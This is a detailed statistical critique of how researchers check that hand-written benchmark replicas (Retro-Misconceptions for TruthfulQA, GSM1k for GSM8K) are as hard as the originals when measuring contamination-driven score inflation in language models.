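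*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula that yields about 1,240 questions per set for a 5-point margin and 80% power. That is too few, because the formula accounts for the chance of failure in only one of the two tests, and both must succeed. The actual power would be 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 1,710 questions per set if the sets are equally hard, and about 3,430 if the replica is really 2 points harder.

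No universal rule sets the margin, but Tomek and colleagues recommend stating and justifying it. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (a version that needs less memory) performs as well as its original, and found that none had stated a margin in advance. Even a stated margin can be too wide. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* describes four versions of a test for people that all passed as equivalent in response time, but the margin was 60% of a standard deviation, a medium-sized difference by a common convention. For a replica, the margin should depend on how much inflation researchers hope to measure. If they accept a margin of 5 points and then find a 10-point gap for a new model, up to half of that gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

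An equivalence test also can't correct for a floor effect. A model that scores 1% on each of two 1,000-question sets easily passes the test at a 5-point margin because its scores hardly vary.

### Error bars for small sets

The formulas so far rely on an approximation that works well for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that the usual error bars for a single score are too narrow on small benchmarks. With 100 questions, intervals that should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question wrong, the usual formula gives error bars of zero width.

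For two different question sets, they recommend a Bayesian interval. The calculation starts with every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, then uses the answers to find which accuracies are plausible for each set and the range of differences between them. If an old model gets all 50 questions wrong in both sets, the gap is 0 plus or minus about 6 points, whereas the usual formula gives 0 plus or minus 0.

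Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, instead misses real differences too often. Such a conservative test is useful when researchers want to claim that a new model's score is inflated. But a replica passes the difficulty check by showing no difference, so a conservative test makes the check easier to pass.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also simulated tests with fewer than 100 questions. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed answers, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 questions. Better intervals show the uncertainty more accurately, but 50 questions still provide less information than 1,500.

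### How the old model's uncertainty affects the inflation estimate

The estimate of inflation is G(new) − G(old), so it is affected by errors in both gaps. If these errors were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be the square root of the sum of the two gaps' squared standard errors.

In the earlier example, a new model scores 80 on the original and 70 on the replica, while an old one scores 48 and 42. If each set has 500 questions, the new model's 10-point gap has a 95% margin of error of 5.3 points, and the old model's 6-point gap has a margin of 6.2. Subtracting the old model's gap from the new model's gives 4 points of inflation with a margin of 8.1, so the data are compatible with both no inflation and 12 points of it.

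Both models answer the same questions, so the errors are not quite independent. If the replica happens to contain some unusually hard questions, both gaps grow, and subtracting one from the other removes part of this chance effect. Miller's formula for paired comparisons accounts for this. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' answers, the margin falls from 8.1 to 6.8 points.

A weak old model limits this benefit. As Kotawala (2026) notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, two models with very different scores can't have strongly correlated results. For scores of 80 and 48, the correlation can't exceed 0.48, even if the new model solves every question the old one solves.

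The same data lead to a much stronger claim under the pass-or-fail rule. The old model's 6-point gap is just short of statistical significance, so the replica passes the difficulty test. If it also passes the other three tests, the new model's whole 10-point gap counts as inflation, with a margin of 5.3. Reporting 4 plus or minus 6.8 would be more accurate, although that margin covers only chance, not any real difference between D(new) and D(old).

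### Several old models answering the same questions

Testing more old models may not reduce the uncertainty much, because an unlucky selection of questions affects every model at once. Models also tend to fail on the same questions, as in the commonsense test above, and often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about twice the baseline rate or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer.

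*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern on a benchmark of Colombian law. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The design effect formula also applies with models in place of questions. If the chance errors in different models' gaps have a correlation of 0.5, three models give only as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and no number of models can give as much as more than two. Averaging the gaps of three old models would therefore give a margin of error 18% smaller than one model would, compared with 42% smaller if their errors were independent. Models with a range of abilities still help check the difficulty profile, but only more questions can reduce the chance error that all the models share.

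### Many results and the 95% band

Haimes and colleagues run each old model with several versions of the prompt, plot a point for each version's scores on the two sets, and require that no point fall outside a 95% band. A perfectly matched replica has a 5% chance of failing on any single point. With 12 independent points, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The points share questions and models, so the true chance of failing is lower than 46%, but it still rises with each added prompt.

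*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for researchers who compare every pair of models on a benchmark. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of results. For 12 results, this widens the band from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,750 questions per set instead of 1,570. Arawjo considers such corrections too conservative when the comparisons share questions.

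A conservative correction leads researchers to claim fewer differences between models on a leaderboard, but in the difficulty check it widens the band and lets more mismatched replicas through. Equivalence tests avoid this problem because they need no correction. If every old model must pass an equivalence test at the 5% level, the chance of accepting a replica that is outside the margin for any of them is at most 5%. However, a good replica fails more often under this rule unless the question sets are large.

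Another option is to average the old models' results on each question and run one test on the averages. This correctly accounts for the overlap between models, but it can hide a mismatch like the one in the split replica.

Repeated attempts cause the opposite problem, because they give a replica that is too hard more chances to pass. Haimes and colleagues expect a replica to fail at first and tell its writers to revise it until it passes. If a team wrote three fresh versions of 500 questions, all 10 points too hard, the chance that at least one would pass is about 31%, compared with 11% for a single version. A final test on old models that were not used during the revisions would not fully solve this, because the test would use the same lucky selection of questions. The team would also need new questions that it had not used to decide when to stop revising.

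## The check on a replica of TruthfulQA

Haimes and colleagues introduced the difficulty check in a study of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. They wrote a replica of one part of it by hand and tested three old models on both sets. Each model's two scores differed by at most 3.3 points. They then tested twenty newer models. Some scored up to 16 points lower on the replica, which the researchers attributed to the original having been public. But the sets were small and the old models were weak, so a somewhat harder replica could have produced much the same results.

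### What TruthfulQA asks

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered only that the mirror would shatter. Models learn such superstitions from human writing, so a model that imitates that writing better may repeat them more often. In 2021, the largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person.

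Haimes and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones per question. None of the models that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 did significantly better than chance on the multiple-choice questions, so pre-release models for this benchmark score close to chance.

### Why the replica leaves out the adversarial questions

Lin and colleagues filtered some of TruthfulQA's questions against GPT-3. They tried each candidate question several times on the largest version of the model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, known as the adversarial questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 questions, which they did not filter.

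Suppose GPT-3 and another model can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and that which questions one can answer is independent of which the other can. If we keep only the questions that GPT-3 fails, GPT-3 scores 0% and the other model still scores 50%. Real models share more failures than this, but the filtered set will still be harder for GPT-3 and its close relatives than for equally able models of other kinds.

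An unfiltered replica would therefore seem much easier than the original when tested on old GPT-3 models, but less so when tested on a new model with different weaknesses. To match the whole benchmark, Haimes and colleagues would have needed to filter their questions with the same GPT-3 model, which was no longer available, so they replicated only the non-adversarial questions in the largest category, Misconceptions. Those questions were not filtered, but GPT-3 still influenced them, because Lin and colleagues wrote them with its mistakes in mind.

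### A pilot in which equal scores were misleading

The project began at a hackathon in November 2023. *Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets* (Haimes, Philippon and colleagues, 2023) describes two replicas of the whole Misconceptions category, which has 100 questions. The team wrote 24 questions by hand from published lists of misconceptions. GPT-4 generated another 99, and the team deleted 27 of these so that Davinci-002, an old GPT-3 model, would score the same on the rest as on the original. The table shows the percentage scores.

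| Model | Original | Handwritten replica | GPT-4's replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64 | 63 | 88 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86 | 68 | 92 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 93 | 75 | 93 |

Davinci-002 scored about the same on all three sets, but GPT-3.5 scored 24 points higher on GPT-4's questions than on the original. That is about 3.5 standard errors, too much to put down to chance. Exposure to the original can't be the reason either, since it would have raised the score on the original. GPT-4's questions were almost certainly much easier for GPT-3.5, although the team had adjusted them to be equally hard for Davinci-002. **Matching the difficulty for one weak old model did not match it for a stronger one.**

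The newer GPT-4 lost 18 points on the handwritten questions. The team reported that the difference was not statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 did not appear to have gamed the benchmark. However, with question sets of 100 and 24, an 18-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which would normally count as significant. Davinci-002's scores are too imprecise to show whether score inflation or harder questions caused GPT-4's drop, because its 3-point gap on these sets has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points.

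### Writing Retro-Misconceptions

For the 2024 study, Haimes and colleagues wrote a new replica, Retro-Misconceptions, without using language models at any stage, to keep model biases out of the questions. They recommend basing each new question on a randomly chosen original question. The writer keeps the topic and sentence structure as close as possible but asks about a different fact.

Writers should first look for patterns in the original. Many TruthfulQA questions begin with "What happens if", and the United States comes up far more often than any other country. Several options for a question often mean nearly the same thing. "I have no comment" is a frequent option and is almost always correct. The replica should share these patterns and contain the same kinds of mistakes as the original. It should leave out events and discoveries from after the original's release.

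The first version of the replica failed the team's similarity tests, so the team revised it until it passed. To find differences, they compared how often words and short phrases occurred in the two sets, and drew maps that placed questions with similar meanings close together. They also trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and looked at which words it relied on, but it often relied on full stops.

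### How the models gave their answers

Lin and colleagues scored a multiple-choice answer by the probability the model assigned to each option. Many commercial services no longer provide these probabilities, and the method puts long options at a disadvantage. Haimes and colleagues instead showed the model all the options and asked it to copy one exactly. If the reply matched none of them, they asked for the option's number and then, if that failed, its letter.

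They then moved each option one place along and asked again. They sampled at least five answers, and continued until the model had chosen one option at least three more times than any other. If this hadn't happened after 100 attempts, they took the most frequent choice. An earlier workshop paper by Haimes and colleagues required at least ten samples, and marked the answer wrong if no option was far enough ahead after 100. The two papers report the same score gaps for the two models that appear in both.

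Even with this much repetition, the scores varied from run to run. For the three old models, the standard deviation was between 0.8 and 2.8 points, depending on the model and the set.

### The four tests

A replica passes each of the four tests if it shows no difference from the original at the 5% significance level. Three of the tests compare the wording and content of the questions:

- **Human distinguishability.** Twenty-three people each saw ten labelled questions from each set. They then had ten rounds in which to pick the replica question out of three. They were right 31.3% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%. GPT-4o, which took a similar test, was right 28% of the time.
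- **Prediction accuracy.** The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on four fifths of the questions to recognise which set each came from, then tested it on the rest. They repeated this so that every question was in the test part once. BERT was right 53.7% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.
- **Semantic similarity.** Another model converted each question and its options into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. The researchers measured how alike the questions within each set were and compared the results with 10,000 random divisions of the combined questions. The p-values were 6.67% for the original and 93.48% for the replica. The workshop paper required both to be between 5% and 95%, so this was a narrow pass.

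The fourth test, similarity of difficulty, is the check with pre-release models, which uses the 95% band described in the previous section.

### What the old models' scores show

The old models were GPT-NeoX 20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI's Babbage-002 and Davinci-002. The check assumes that their training data ends before September 2021, when TruthfulQA came out. Haimes and colleagues report these gaps, in percentage points:

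| Model | Difficulty gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 | at least 50% |
| Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 | at least 50% |
| Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 | at least 50% |

They don't state whether they subtracted the replica score from the original score or the reverse. For newer models, they define inflation as the score on the original minus the score on the replica. If the table follows the same convention, the replica was slightly easier for the old models. But a chart of inflation in the workshop paper runs from −25 to 15 points, which suggests that it shows lower scores on the replica as negative. If the table does this too, the replica was slightly harder for them. Subtracting Davinci-002's gap from the 11.1 points reported for GPT-4 would give an inflation estimate of 14.4 points on the first reading and 7.8 on the second.

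They also don't say what the ± means or how many questions each set has. The original set can have at most 100, the size of the whole Misconceptions category, and must have fewer if any of those are adversarial. If Davinci-002 scored about 36%, as it did in the pilot, then with 100 original questions the 95% margin on the gap would be at least 9 points, however many questions the replica had. The reported ±8.0 is smaller than that, so it is probably one standard error. The p-value supports this, because a gap of 3.3 points with a standard error of 8.0 gives a p-value of 68%. If 8.0 were the 95% margin, the p-value would be about 42%, below the reported minimum.

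Davinci-002's 95% margin of error is then about 16 points. Depending on the sign convention, its gap is compatible with a replica that is 19 points harder or one that is 12 points harder. It would pass an equivalence test only if the test allowed a difference of more than 16 points, which is larger than the highest inflation the study reports. The standard errors for Babbage-002 and Davinci-002 are consistent with sets of roughly 70 to 90 questions each. At that size, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 20 points or more.

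GPT-NeoX's margin of error is smaller, at ±2.8, but it seems to cover only the variation between the model's repeated runs on the original, which was 2.84 points. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which must be several points larger with question sets this small.

Two of the three models are also GPT-3 models from the same company, so their errors are probably correlated.

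### How the researchers boosted the old models

Haimes and colleagues tried to raise the old models' scores in three ways. They let the model choose several answers, put five solved examples from the dataset in the prompt, or used the "helpful" prompt that Lin and colleagues had written to encourage truthful answers. The workshop paper also mentions a prompt that asks for intermediate reasoning. The researchers argue that if the two sets match, an old model should score about the same on both with any of these methods.

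The boosted results appear only in the workshop paper's scatter plot, as points labelled "Amplified". The plot doesn't identify the model or the boost behind each point, and neither paper gives the scores in a table, so readers can't tell how much each boost helped or whether it let an old model answer questions it had failed before.

Some boosts can raise a score without doing this. If a model may choose two of a question's five options, the score from guessing rises from 20% to 40%. The "helpful" prompt increased the share of true answers that GPT-3 gave in its own words, but Lin and colleagues found no significant change in the share that were both true and informative. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt might just lead a model to choose "I have no comment", which is usually correct. Lin and colleagues also advised against using solved examples from TruthfulQA, suspecting that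 they would make a model look more truthful than it is in practice.

### The inflation found in newer models

The researchers then tested twenty newer models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The largest inflation was 16 points. An earlier abstract by Haimes and colleagues, which covered 16 models, had reported at most 10 points. For three of the newer models, the researchers compared inflation with results from a test by Deng and colleagues, in which the model has to fill in a hidden wrong answer from a TruthfulQA question. An exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the benchmark in training.

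| Model | Inflation, in points | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.1 | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 11.1 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5 | 15% |

The matches show that all three models had been exposed to TruthfulQA, so some inflation is plausible. They don't confirm its size, and the model with the most matches had the least inflation. Haimes and colleagues expected models with more matches to have more inflation but point out that three models are too few to tell whether they do.

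Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. In the pilot, a version of Mistral 7B scored 59% on the original Misconceptions questions. With a score of about 59% and at most 100 original questions, the standard error of the gap is at least 4.9 points, even if the replica has unlimited questions. A gap of 8.5 points is then at most 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

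### Whether difficulty could explain the gaps

The difficulty test showed that three old models' scores were compatible with the original and the replica being equally hard. Those scores are also compatible with a replica hard enough to produce much of the inflation. Haimes and colleagues argue that any statistically significant gap must come from what they call evaluation gaming, because they used the same method on both sets and the replica had passed this test. Their conclusion does not follow, because the test did not show that the sets were equally hard for the newer models.

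A rough calculation with the Rasch curve shows that a single, fairly modest difference in difficulty could explain both newer models' gaps without being detectable in Davinci-002's gap. The calculation uses the pilot's scores on the original (36% for Davinci-002, 64% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for the earlier GPT-4) and assumes that guessing gives 20%. If GPT-3.5 had no inflation, its 13.1-point gap would require a replica about two thirds of a unit harder. Davinci-002 would lose only about 7 points on such a replica, less than one standard error of its measured gap. If GPT-4 had no inflation, its 11.1-point gap would require a replica about three quarters of a unit harder, on which Davinci-002 would lose about 8 points. Davinci-002's measured gap of −3.3 points is within 1.4 standard errors of either prediction, whichever sign convention applies.

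A later set of misconceptions might be harder, especially for newer models, because the replica has to ask about facts that the original doesn't cover. If Lin and colleagues took many of the best-known misconceptions, those left over would tend to be more obscure. A model that knows most of the well-known ones would then lose points on the replica, while one that guesses on most questions in both sets would lose few.

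Old and new models may also fail for different reasons. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, unlike in 2021, and attributes this partly to later training that encourages truthfulness. An old model may get a question wrong because a falsehood is popular, while a new one may get it wrong because the truth is obscure. Two sets of questions whose falsehoods are equally popular could still differ in how obscure the true answers are.

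The answer options could also cause scores to differ. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory choose the correct answer 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. For example, if several options are paraphrases of one another, none of them can be the only correct answer, so the odd one out is a good guess. A capable model could use this trick on questions it had never seen, while a weak old model might not. If the replica's options gave fewer such clues, the capable model would score lower on it than on the original, even without contamination.

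Haimes and colleagues told writers to offer similar options, as TruthfulQA does, which should limit this effect. There is also evidence that models made little use of the clues. TruthfulQA's creators made a new version with only two options per question, and nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, even though the old version's extra options could have helped them. The creators still recommend the new version because future models may exploit the clues in the old one. The new version has clues too. *Judging by the Cover* had to remove about 40% of the new version's 790 question pairs before an automated test using only surface features scored close to chance.

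One argument for real inflation is that a harder replica should lower the scores of similarly able models by about the same number of points. If two such models have very different gaps between their original and replica scores, the difference is more likely to come from exposure, because both answered the same questions, so chance in selecting the questions affected both alike. Haimes and colleagues report p-values for each model's gap, but testing whether the gaps differ between models would better separate exposure from difficulty.

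Even a score gap that came entirely from exposure wouldn't show that developers had cheated, because deliberate and implicit gaming can both produce one. In their pilot, Haimes and colleagues called gaming implicit when test questions get into training data by accident or when developers choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Their paper defines evaluation gaming broadly enough to include accidental contamination, although it also concludes that developers will game evaluations if nobody oversees them.

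### What passing four tests adds

Haimes and colleagues don't rely on the old models alone, and a replica that passes all four of their tests is better supported than one that passes only the difficulty test. With 230 answers, the human test had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if people could pick out the replica question 42% of the time instead of 33%. Together with the BERT test, its results make an obvious difference in style or topic unlikely, and make it less likely that the replica tests an entirely different kind of knowledge.

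These tests provide much less evidence about difficulty. A question about a famous misconception can have the same length, structure and topic as one about an obscure misconception, and neither the participants nor BERT had to answer the questions. Passing the three tests of wording and content therefore can't make up for a difficulty test that would probably miss a difference of 10 points.

The repeated revisions weaken the evidence further if the team checked the old models' scores after each round. The papers don't report how many rounds there were or which tests the earlier versions failed. Most of the tools they describe detect differences in wording and topic, and fixing those legitimately improves a replica. But the guide also recommends matching the number of answer options because this is likely to help with the difficulty test. Matching them removes a real difference between the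 sets, but it can also bring the old models' scores closer together even if one set's facts are still harder.

New questions would help more than further tests on the same ones. Parts of Retro-Misconceptions have been online since the beginning of 2024, and Haimes and colleagues say it is accurate only for models with earlier training cutoffs. Researchers would have to write another replica to measure inflation in current models. They could make it larger than the first, but there would still be at most 100 non-adversarial Misconceptions questions, so they would also need to include other categories of TruthfulQA.

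## The check on a replica of GSM8K

GSM1k, the replica of GSM8K, has 1,205 questions, probably more than ten times as many as Retro-Misconceptions. Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on it than on GSM8K. Scale AI, the data company that made GSM1k, also tested two old models and found minimal differences between their scores on the two sets. Chance affects scores less with this many questions, but the old models could do so little grade-school mathematics that their scores are weak evidence of equal difficulty. Tests on people and the scores of newer models add some information, but not enough to rule out a difference of a few points.

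### How Scale AI matched the questions

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its test set has 1,319 of them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how people hired by Scale AI wrote new problems in the same style, without help from language models. In one problem, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each, and the task is to find the price per share at which he would make a $24 profit.

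Zhang and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the number of steps in its solution. GSM8K's solutions mark each calculation with a tag, so a program could count the steps. The team asked writers for problems with each number of steps in the same proportion as in GSM8K. A writer assigned a four-step problem saw three GSM8K problems with about four steps. The team calls the measure rough, because the solutions are not all formatted alike and a problem with more steps isn't always harder.

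The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problems where their answer differed from the intended one. That left 1,419 problems, of which 1,375 passed a final quality audit.

The team's last step was to match the size of the answers. Language models do worse with large numbers even when a problem is otherwise the same, and the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's. The team removed problems until the two distributions were as close as possible. Early versions of the paper describe 1,250 problems and report drops of up to 13 points for newer models. The November 2024 version has 1,205 problems and reports drops of up to 8 points.

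Matching the number of steps and the size of the answers removes two likely causes of a difference in difficulty. It doesn't control for how confusingly a problem is worded, how much irrelevant detail it contains or what everyday knowledge it needs. Zhang and colleagues describe the two sets as highly similar but not identically distributed.

### What the old models scored

Zhang and colleagues chose GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B for the difficulty check, reasoning that both came out before GSM8K. GPT-2 came out earlier, in 2019, but GPT-NeoX-20B came out afterwards, in 2022. It still counts as a pre-release model because its developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text completed in 2020.

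The same is true of Pythia-12B, which came out in 2023. Zhang and colleagues list its scores but didn't use it for the check. Pythia's training text is public, and *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) points out that anyone can therefore verify that the test questions are not in it.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with two prompts. The standard prompt contains five solved problems chosen at random from GSM8K's training set. The alternative prompt contains eight simple problems from elsewhere and uses a different answer format. The table gives the old models' scores as percentages. The November 2024 version of the paper doesn't list figures for GPT-NeoX-20B, so those come from an earlier version's results for 1,250 problems.

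The last two columns show each result as an estimated gap for a model that scores 50% on GSM8K. The estimates use the Rasch curve and assume that all questions within a set are equally difficult. A positive number means that GSM1k is harder.

| Model | Prompt | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap at 50% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | standard | 0.9 | 0.7 | 8 | −14 to 27 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | standard | 5.9 | 5.6 | 1 | −7 to 10 |
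| GPT-NeoX-20B | alternative | 7.6 | 7.0 | 2 | −5 to 9 |
| Pythia-12B | standard | 3.6 | 2.5 | 9 | −2 to 20 |
| Pythia-12B | alternative | 4.9 | 3.0 | 12 | 2 to 22 |

GPT-2 XL got about 12 questions right on GSM8K and 8 on GSM1k. Both scores are close to zero, so the small gap between them is almost no evidence about difficulty. Some of the correct answers may have been luck, because the scoring software accepts the last number in the model's response. Scale AI matched the sizes of the answers in the two sets, so lucky answers should be about equally common in both, however hard the problems are.

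The score also depends on details of the procedure. An earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-2 XL scored 2.1% on GSM8K and 1.7% on GSM1k. The model's GSM8K score fell by more than half between versions, even though GSM8K had not changed. That drop is much larger than the gap between its scores on the two sets.

GPT-NeoX-20B is more useful. It answers about 78 questions correctly on GSM8K and 70 on GSM1k, which makes a very large mismatch unlikely. But these scores don't rule out a replica on which a middling model would score nearly 10 points lower than on the original. That is more than the largest drop that Zhang and colleagues report for any newer model.

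Pythia-12B's results suggest that GSM1k is harder than GSM8K. With the alternative prompt, the model solved about 65 GSM8K problems and 36 GSM1k problems, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. GSM1k would therefore fail the difficulty test under Haimes and colleagues' rule that no result may fall outside the 95% band. However, this is the most extreme of five results, and a Bonferroni correction for five would raise the threshold to 2.58 standard errors, which is more than this gap.

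The difference between the results of Pythia-12B and GPT-NeoX-20B could be due to chance. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, suggests that a model able to solve half the problems would lose 4 to 6 points because the replica is harder. The 95% margin is at least 6 points either way, so the two benchmarks could also be equally hard. The estimate is also a long extrapolation from models that could solve only a few problems, presumably the easiest.

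The paper's results table labels its p-values for such gaps as two-tailed, but they fit a one-tailed test. For Pythia-12B with the standard prompt, a one-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.055 and a two-tailed test gives about 0.11. A one-tailed test makes sense for detecting inflation, since exposure to GSM8K should only raise a model's score on it. But a difficulty check needs the two-tailed value because a replica can be either easier or harder than the original.

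### How people did on the two sets

Zhang and colleagues also asked 14 people who had not written any of the problems to solve as many as they could in 15 minutes. On average, they solved 4.07 GSM8K problems (standard deviation 0.93) and 4.36 GSM1k problems (standard deviation 1.11). The researchers concluded that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K or slightly easier, and that difficulty is unlikely to explain large drops in models' scores.

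The averages correspond to only 57 correct answers on GSM8K and 61 on GSM1k. If each set had a separate group of 14 people, the difference of 0.29 problems would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.8, so people might solve anywhere from 12% fewer to 27% more problems on GSM1k than on GSM8K in the same time. Scale AI's *Math*, the page for a leaderboard based on GSM1k, gives the number of people as 20, which would narrow the range only a little.

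The test measured speed as well as success. But even if people work at a similar pace on both sets, models may not score similarly on them, since exam questions that are hard for students are often easy for models. A long but simple problem slows a person down, while a short one with a misleading phrase may lead a model to a wrong answer.

In another test, 19 people saw five problems at a time, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for finding the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The difference is 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant. With this many attempts, the 95% interval ends at about 24%, so people can probably pick out the new problems only slightly more often than chance, if at all. As with Retro-Misconceptions, such a test provides little evidence about difficulty.

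### Strong models that score higher on GSM1k

Several strong models scored slightly higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues point to the Claude models in particular and see these scores as further evidence that GSM1k is slightly easier. That conclusion fits the timed test but conflicts with Pythia-12B's results.

Much of the conflict disappears when people read the models' answers. The scoring software can mark a correct answer wrong if the model adds another number after it or writes 24.0 instead of 24. With automatic scoring, Claude 3 Opus got 80.2% on GSM8K and 82.5% on GSM1k. When people extracted the answers, it got 95.5% and 95.2%. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had also scored more than 2 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and that difference shrank to less than 1 point.

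Zhang and colleagues had people read the answers of ten models that scored above 79% on GSM8K. Seven of the ten scored slightly lower on GSM1k, and the largest drop was 1.7 points. These scores provide little evidence that GSM1k is easier, but they can't show that the sets are equally hard. For a model that scores 95% on both sets, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points. Because the model is so close to the maximum score, a difference in difficulty that would lower a middling model's score by nearly 9 points could fall within that margin.

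### The drops in newer models

Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, and Zhang and colleagues regard both families as systematically overfitted to GSM8K. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. The researchers suggest this may be because a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen GSM8K. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the leading developers filter their training data more carefully, because Mistral's largest model showed no drop although its smaller ones did.

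Between these extremes, every model that scored from 40 to 70% on GSM8K scored lower on GSM1k. The Rasch curve predicts the same pattern for a replica that is harder throughout. The old models' scores can't rule out a harder replica, because they were all near the floor.

Differences between mid-scoring models are better evidence of exposure. Phi-2 scored 56.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on GSM1k, a drop of 7.4 points. Llama 2 70B had similar ability, scoring 53.8% on GSM8K, but dropped only 2.2 points. Added difficulty should have lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. The 5-point difference between their drops is about two standard errors, which is suggestive for a single pair.

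Llama 2 70B also helps to limit how much harder GSM1k can be, even though it isn't a pre-release model. If it had seen GSM8K, that should have widened its gap, so the part due to difficulty is unlikely to be larger than the whole gap. Allowing for chance, that part is at most about 6 points for this model. This limit is somewhat optimistic because Llama 2 70B has one of the smallest gaps among the middling models, which may be partly luck. Still, it is a middling model, and its scores are better evidence of difficulty for such models than GPT-2's 20 correct answers are. Added difficulty could explain a few points of the drops, but probably not all of an 8-point drop.

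Zhang and colleagues also looked for direct signs that models had seen GSM8K's test set. They calculated the probability each open model assigned to the test set's text, adjusted for length. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between their scores on GSM8K and the replica, with a rank correlation of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.03. This supports partial memorization, although a model trained on more mathematical text might assign a high probability to GSM8K without having seen it.

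The exceptions show that models with more exposure to GSM8K don't always have more inflated scores. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models but similar gaps. The Llemma models had high probabilities and almost no gap, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B further trained on mathematics, had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low probability.

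Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers train on data resembling GSM8K or choose between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. Either practice could inflate scores even if no questions leaked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI evaluations, similarly concludes that the GSM1k results show a link between exposure and the gaps but don't separate contamination from other explanations.

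### How the prompt changed the gaps

The alternative prompt reduced the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k by about 1 point on average. For some models it made a much larger difference, as these percentage scores from an earlier version of the paper show:

| Model | Prompt | GSM8K | GSM1k | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | standard | 76.9 | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | alternative | 81.0 | 79.1 | 1.9 |
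| Phi-3-mini (4k) | standard | 78.2 | 68.4 | 9.8 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | alternative | 80.1 | 76.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | standard | 18.5 | 20.7 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | alternative | 75.4 | 64.6 | 10.8 |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that solved GSM8K problems in the prompt make a model more likely to draw on what it has memorized. If so, removing those problems should have lowered the scores on GSM8K. Instead, Mixtral and Phi-3-mini scored higher on both sets, and the gap closed because their scores rose much more on GSM1k.

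Answer format might explain some of this. With the standard prompt, these models may have given more correct answers to GSM1k problems in a form that the software couldn't read. Zhang and colleagues found that having people read the answers made no meaningful difference to the gaps, but they didn't include Phi-3-mini or Mixtral-8x22B in this comparison.

The choice of prompt can strongly affect a comparison, as it did for DeepSeek-Math. With the standard prompt, the model scored about 20% on both sets, and GSM1k looked slightly easier. With the alternative prompt, it solved most of the problems, and the gap between the sets was nearly 11 points. Low scores can hide a difference between the sets whether a model lacks the ability or can do the mathematics but gives its answers in the wrong form.

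To find out which part of the alternative prompt mattered, the team kept the prompt's format but filled it with GSM8K problems. The results varied considerably with the choice of problems, though the overall pattern of drops remained. The team also varied the number of solved examples in the standard prompt from one to ten, and the most overfitted model families still had a gap at almost every number.

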